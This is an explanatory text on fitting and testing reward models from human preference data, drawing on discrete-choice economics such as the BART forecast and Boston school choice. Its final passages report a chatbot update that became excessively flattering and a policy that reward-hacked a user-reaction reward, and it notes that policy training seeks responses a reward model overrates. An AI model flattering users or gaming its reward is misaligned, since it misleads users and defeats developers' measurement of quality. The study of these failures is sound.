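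*Whose Preferences?*, a set of slides that accompanies the Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, compares these options for a tool that helps researchers write peer reviews. Weighting by volume gives the most stable estimates but favours senior researchers, who write more reviews. The tool then suits them better, so they use it more and supply still more data. The slides recommend recruiting a minimum number of people from each group rather than relying on large weights later, since no weight can represent a group that has no annotators.

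Weighting comparisons in a pooled fit produces the Borda count of the reweighted population, so it corrects each group's share of the comparisons but still limits the influence of strong preferences. To obtain a weighted average of utilities, a developer has to estimate each group's utilities first and then apply the weights. Both methods assume that annotators resemble the users they represent. People who take annotation work may differ from others of the same age in patience or familiarity with chatbots, and weights based on age won't remove those differences.

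The developer must also decide which preferences to count. The slides use Amartya Sen's distinction between preferences about one's own outcomes and "nosy" preferences about other people's. An annotator may reject the full-page ibuprofen answer because they wouldn't want to read it, or because they think nobody should receive it. Personalisation can satisfy the first preference without affecting anyone else, but the second concerns what other users see. The recorded choice is the same in both cases, so the instructions should tell annotators whether to judge a response for themselves or for everyone.

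## Testing a fitted reward model before optimising against it

Every rule for combining people's utilities uses estimates of them, so estimation errors carry over into the objective. Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, the share of comparisons kept out of training where the annotator picked the higher-scoring response. A model can reach the highest possible accuracy and still rank responses incorrectly by average utility.

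### What held-out accuracy misses

Three populations produce almost the same comparisons between responses A and B when λ is 1.

| Population | A's win rate | Same person picks A twice | Average utility favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A by 1.16 | 76.2% | 58% | A, by 1.16 |
| 80% prefer A by 3, 20% prefer B by 5 | 76.3% | 73% | A, by 1.4 |
| 80% prefer A by 3, 20% prefer B by 15 | 76.2% | 73% | B, by 0.6 |

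A reward model that scores A higher correctly predicts annotators' choices 76% of the time in all three populations, and no model that sees only the two responses could do better. In the third population, though, the model gives the higher score to the response with the lower average utility.

Two choices by the same person distinguish the first population from the others, but hardly help tell the second from the third. Members of the minority pick A about once in 150 choices if they prefer B by 5 units, and about once in 3 million if they prefer it by 15. A misclick rate of 1% would hide that difference. Some faults therefore show up as bad predictions, and it makes sense to check for these first. Others appear only when the developer changes an assumption and refits the model.

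### Holding out people as well as prompts

If a developer sets aside a random tenth of the comparisons for testing, the same annotators appear in training and testing. A model with separate weights for each annotator can then score well because it has learned these people's tastes. In the earlier example with two classes, the predicted probability of picking the detailed response was 0.72 for an annotator with four recorded choices and 0.55 for a new one. The prediction for a new annotator is the relevant one for users who have never labelled anything.

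Suppose the developer holds out a fifth of the annotators and a fifth of the prompts. If every annotator sees a random selection of prompts, 64% of the comparisons remain for training, 4% combine a new annotator with a new prompt, and the other 32% have either a new annotator or a new prompt. A drop in performance for new annotators suggests that the model has learned the preferences of particular annotators, and a drop for new prompts suggests that it has learned particular texts or topics.

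The error bars on a reward model's accuracy should reflect the number of annotators. Suppose a model is tested on 80 held-out annotators with 50 comparisons each. Its average accuracy is 70%, and its true accuracy varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the average is then about 1.3 points, but treating all 4,000 comparisons as independent would give 0.7.

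### Choice shares within subgroups

A fitted logit matches its training data on average, so its predicted overall shares usually look right, even when its predictions are wrong for groups that the model ignores. For example, a model might predict that annotators will pick the longer response 55% of the time, when the one-third with medical training pick it 75% of the time and the rest 45%. The prediction is right overall, but 20 percentage points too low for the first group and 10 too high for the second.

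Comparing predicted and observed choices within groups of annotators exposes differences that the model has averaged away. Recorded characteristics may miss the groups that matter, so the developer can also group held-out annotators by how often they picked the longer response in their first 25 tasks, then compare the predicted and observed shares of longer responses picked in the next 25. A pooled model predicts roughly the same share for every group. A good mixed logit, updated on the first 25 choices, should predict most of the difference between groups. With 40 groups, about two will fail a 5% test by chance, so surprising mismatches between prediction and observation need to be confirmed on new data.

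### Comparing models by likelihood

Predictions of 51% and 95% count equally towards accuracy. They differ in log-likelihood, which falls by 0.71 for the first and 3.00 for the second if the annotator picks the other response. For new annotators, the developer should calculate the probability of each person's whole sequence of choices. In the second population in the table, a model that assumed identical tastes would give the correct probability for any single choice, but with two choices from each of 80 people, its log-likelihood would be about 24 units below the correct model's.

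Information criteria penalise extra parameters instead of holding out data. The penalty per parameter is 2 under the Akaike criterion and ln n under the BIC, where n is the sample size. When each annotator makes several choices, n could be the number of annotators or the number of comparisons. With 400 annotators and 20,000 comparisons, the BIC penalty per parameter is 6.0 by the first count and 9.9 by the second. Both criteria suit a small mixed logit over named features, but not a neural reward model, which has billions of weights and whose training usually stops before the likelihood reaches its maximum. Held-out likelihood works for both models, and it exposes overfitting as well as a taste distribution with the wrong shape.

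### Refitting under different assumptions

One test is to refit the model with different tails on the taste distribution. The developer should convert both sets of estimates to the same unit and count how many pairs of responses change order by average utility, leaving out near-ties. If many pairs change order, further training on the same data won't help. The developer needs better evidence about strength of preference, or an objective that depends less on it.

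Another test is to refit the model after changing how often each response appears, which would make no difference with unlimited data if a logit is correct. Developers can do this without new labels by giving more weight to comparisons that involve, say, one source model's responses. If the ranking changes more than it does when they resample annotators, the logit is misspecified. However, Pukdee and colleagues found that errors also depend on how well the comparisons connect the responses. If few comparisons link short answers to long ones, reweighting may change the order of short and long answers through noise alone.

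Randomly varying the list of responses tests IIA directly. Confidence intervals for rewards are also useful, but they measure sampling error under the assumed model and can't be used to detect that the model is wrong.

### What richer features can fix

Giving a reward model a richer representation of each response may not be enough to fix it when it fails these checks. Dong, Yu and Poupart show why in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (June 2026). They call pooled preferences rationalisable if a single reward can reproduce all the win rates.

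Let p be the true win rate for a pair of responses, and let q be the average win rate over all pairs that look the same to the model. A reward's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

average of KL(p ‖ q) + average of KL(q ‖ σ(r₁ − r₂))

The first part, the embedding loss, is the information that the features discard. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining win rates are from any that a single reward could produce. Richer features reduce the embedding loss, but they can raise the agreement cost by exposing more conflicting comparisons.

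In the paper's example, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two-thirds of the time. If the features distinguish all three responses, the best single reward function scores them equally. When the three pairs are equally common, the excess loss is 0.057 per comparison, all of it agreement cost. If the features can't distinguish the first response from the third, every averaged win rate is one half, and the same excess loss is all embedding loss.

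Preferences can fail to be rationalisable even without a majority cycle, as with the three ibuprofen answers.

Dong and colleagues conclude that an intermediate number of features can be best. In simulations and in data on jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. But a reward model can ignore new features that only add distinctions, so with unlimited data and complete fitting, adding them can't raise the lowest achievable loss. One part of the theorem's lower bound on the loss can rise while the loss itself falls. The intermediate minima may instead reflect incomplete fitting or restrictions on the reward. In the DPO tests, the researchers kept one policy fixed and averaged its implied rewards within groups of similar responses, so they didn't find the best policy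 for each set of features.

The result is more useful as a diagnosis than as a reason to remove features. A developer can train a second model on the same features to predict each pair's win rate without giving each response a score. If this model predicts held-out choices much better than the reward model, annotators disagree in ways that a single reward can't represent, and adding features won't close the gap. If both do equally well, richer features may help. Equal performance doesn't show that annotators agree, though, because a constant reward perfectly fits the choices of two equal groups with opposite tastes.

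Dong and colleagues also considered repeated training, in which high-reward responses become more common before each refit. Neither part of the loss was guaranteed to fall, and the total rose over ten simulated rounds. Their analysis has no penalty tying the policy to its original model, so it doesn't directly describe standard RLHF. But it shows that a reward model tested on one set of responses needs testing again when the responses change.

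### The forecast for a railway nobody had used

As training moves a policy away from the responses in the data, the reward model has to predict what people would think of responses unlike any they have judged. McFadden's team had a similar problem when they had to predict how many people would use BART before anyone had ridden it.

Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, describes the test. The team fitted a logit to the journeys of 771 workers surveyed before BART opened, then predicted the choices of a second sample surveyed afterwards. They could calculate BART's journey times and fares. But the model also had a constant for each way of travelling, representing the average value of everything unmeasured, and there was no data to estimate BART's constant. They gave BART reached by car the same constant as a bus reached by car,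 and treated other BART journeys like a bus reached on foot.

| Share of workers | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, without BART on foot | Actual, without BART on foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% | – | – |
| BART, reached by bus or car | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

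The last two columns match the figures that McFadden (2002) published in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, an article based on his Nobel address. The famous forecast of 6.3% therefore leaves out people who walked to BART. With them included, the model predicted a BART share of 12.3%, compared with an actual share of 6.8%. It predicted far too many people walking to BART and too few getting there by bus or car. These errors partly cancelled, but the predicted total was still closer to the official forecast of 15% than to the actual share.

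Train removed the walking option and the four workers who had chosen it, to see how well the model predicted everything else. This is a reasonable diagnostic, but he ran it after the results were known. The close match was also partly due to chance, and McFadden called the team "lucky" in his Nobel lecture. Only 39 of the remaining 631 workers used BART, so sampling error alone was about one percentage point.

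Train traced the errors to two main causes. When the team refitted the model with data from after the opening, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower than the borrowed one, so something unmeasured made that option less attractive than the borrowed constant implied. The data on walking times were also wrong. The team had adapted a computer model of the network planned for 1980, removing bus routes that didn't yet exist but leaving the walking times unchanged. Train found no significant evidence that people valued time on BART differently from time on a bus.

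Violations of IIA seem to have mattered less. The logit overpredicted public transport use by 37%, compared with 35% and 22% for two models that grouped the public transport options. There is also little sign that people's tastes had changed. McCarthy (1982), in *Further evidence on the temporal stability of disaggregate travel demand models*, found that the coefficients of a pre-BART model could be carried over to the period after BART opened.

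A reward model requires an assumption like the borrowed constant. If warnings in the training data usually came with careful research, a new response with many warnings and no research may still get a high score. Transport planners didn't design BART to maximise the travel demand model's forecast, but policy training searches for the responses with the highest predicted reward, so it will tend to find those that the assumption causes the reward model to overrate most.

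Developers can test this before training a policy. They can have the starting model write 16 responses to each prompt, select the one with the highest reward, and record how often they expect it to beat a random response from the same model. New annotators then compare the two. If the prediction is 75% and the observed rate is 60%, 400 comparisons from separate annotators would easily detect the gap, because the standard error is about 2.5 points. As with BART, developers should break down the results by type of response, in case errors cancel in the total. They should repeat the test as the policy changes, since later policies may write responses that the starting model almost never would.

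### Familiar options on new menus

Forecasting choices is easier when the options already exist. In *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, Pathak and Shi (2017) studied a 2014 reform of school choice in Boston and published their predictions before it took effect. For a typical applicant to the younger of two kindergarten grades, the reform added three schools to the menu, removed sixteen and kept nine.

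They first tested their method on the year before the reform. The outcomes fell inside the 95% prediction intervals only about 70% of the time, so they expected their forecasts for the reform to be less precise than the model implied. The pooled logit and the mixed logit performed almost identically, perhaps because the data described applicants in detail. Refitting with choices made after the reform barely improved the predictions, which suggests that tastes had been stable.

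Most of the error came from predicting who would apply. To judge how much this mattered, the researchers compared eight assignment plans on school quality, travel distance and the number of unassigned children. Using the old choice data with the actual applicants changed 5% of the comparisons between plans, relative to a logit refitted after the reform. Using the old choice data with predicted applicants changed 16%, and a rule of thumb reversed nearly a third. In the older kindergarten grade, however, the rule of thumb predicted some outcomes better than the logit because its errors happened to offset errors in the number of applicants.

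A chatbot's equivalent of the applicants is its mix of people and prompts. A developer can score the same candidate policies on the annotation prompts and on a sample of real user prompts. If a different policy scores best on each set, the reward model may be sound but the annotation prompts unrepresentative. Replacing one input at a time, as Pathak and Shi did, helps to locate the problem.

### What people say and what they do

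Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are choices with real consequences, from stated preferences, which are answers to hypothetical questions. Most annotation is closer to stated preferences. For example, an annotator who picks a full-page answer about ibuprofen doesn't have to read more answers like it afterwards.

Stated choices often differ from real ones, a problem known as hypothetical bias. In 2005 James Murphy and co-authors reviewed 28 studies and found that the median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35. But people don't always overstate what they would pay. The same year, David Brownstone and Kenneth Small reported that drivers on toll roads in southern California paid about twice as much to save time as hypothetical questions had implied. One possible reason is that drivers overestimate how long they spend in traffic. So a single correction factor won't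 work for every quality of a response.

Data on real choices also has weaknesses. Time and cost are correlated in it, as mentioned earlier, and it can't include choices of products that don't exist yet. McFadden concluded that carefully designed hypothetical questions had greatly improved forecasts for new products since the BART study.

Researchers often combine both kinds of data. In a method associated with Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa's work from 1990, the two datasets share taste weights but have separate scales and constants:

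real choices: V = β·x + c

stated choices: V = s(β·x + d)

Here x contains the features of an option, s is the scale of the stated choices relative to the real ones, and c and d are constants for particular options. The stated choices help separate features that vary together in real life, while the real choices determine the constants and the scale. The analyst can then test whether the datasets differ only in scale, as in the earlier comparison of staff and crowdworkers. A developer could use the same test for annotators and users, adding weights for qualities, such as length, that may affect the two groups differently.

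Experience with deployed chatbots shows that users' reactions can't simply replace annotators' judgements. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and said that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Small live tests suggested that users liked the update, although some expert testers thought the model behaved slightly oddly. The same year, researchers at Meta trained a reward model to predict when users would give a response a "Love" reaction. Optimising for this reward alongside helpfulness and safety raised "Love" reactions by 28% in a live test, but the researchers also reported reward hacking, in which a policy raises the measured reward without improving its responses to match.

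Thumbs and reactions are still closer to ratings than to behaviour, and they come only from people who choose to click. A developer could instead randomly assign users one of two responses and record whether they rephrase the question, correct the answer or use it in their work. The reward model should predict which response does better on these measures, at least for tasks where users can judge the result. A user who is confidently told the wrong ibuprofen dose may leave satisfied, so the developer also needs expert judgement for questions like that.
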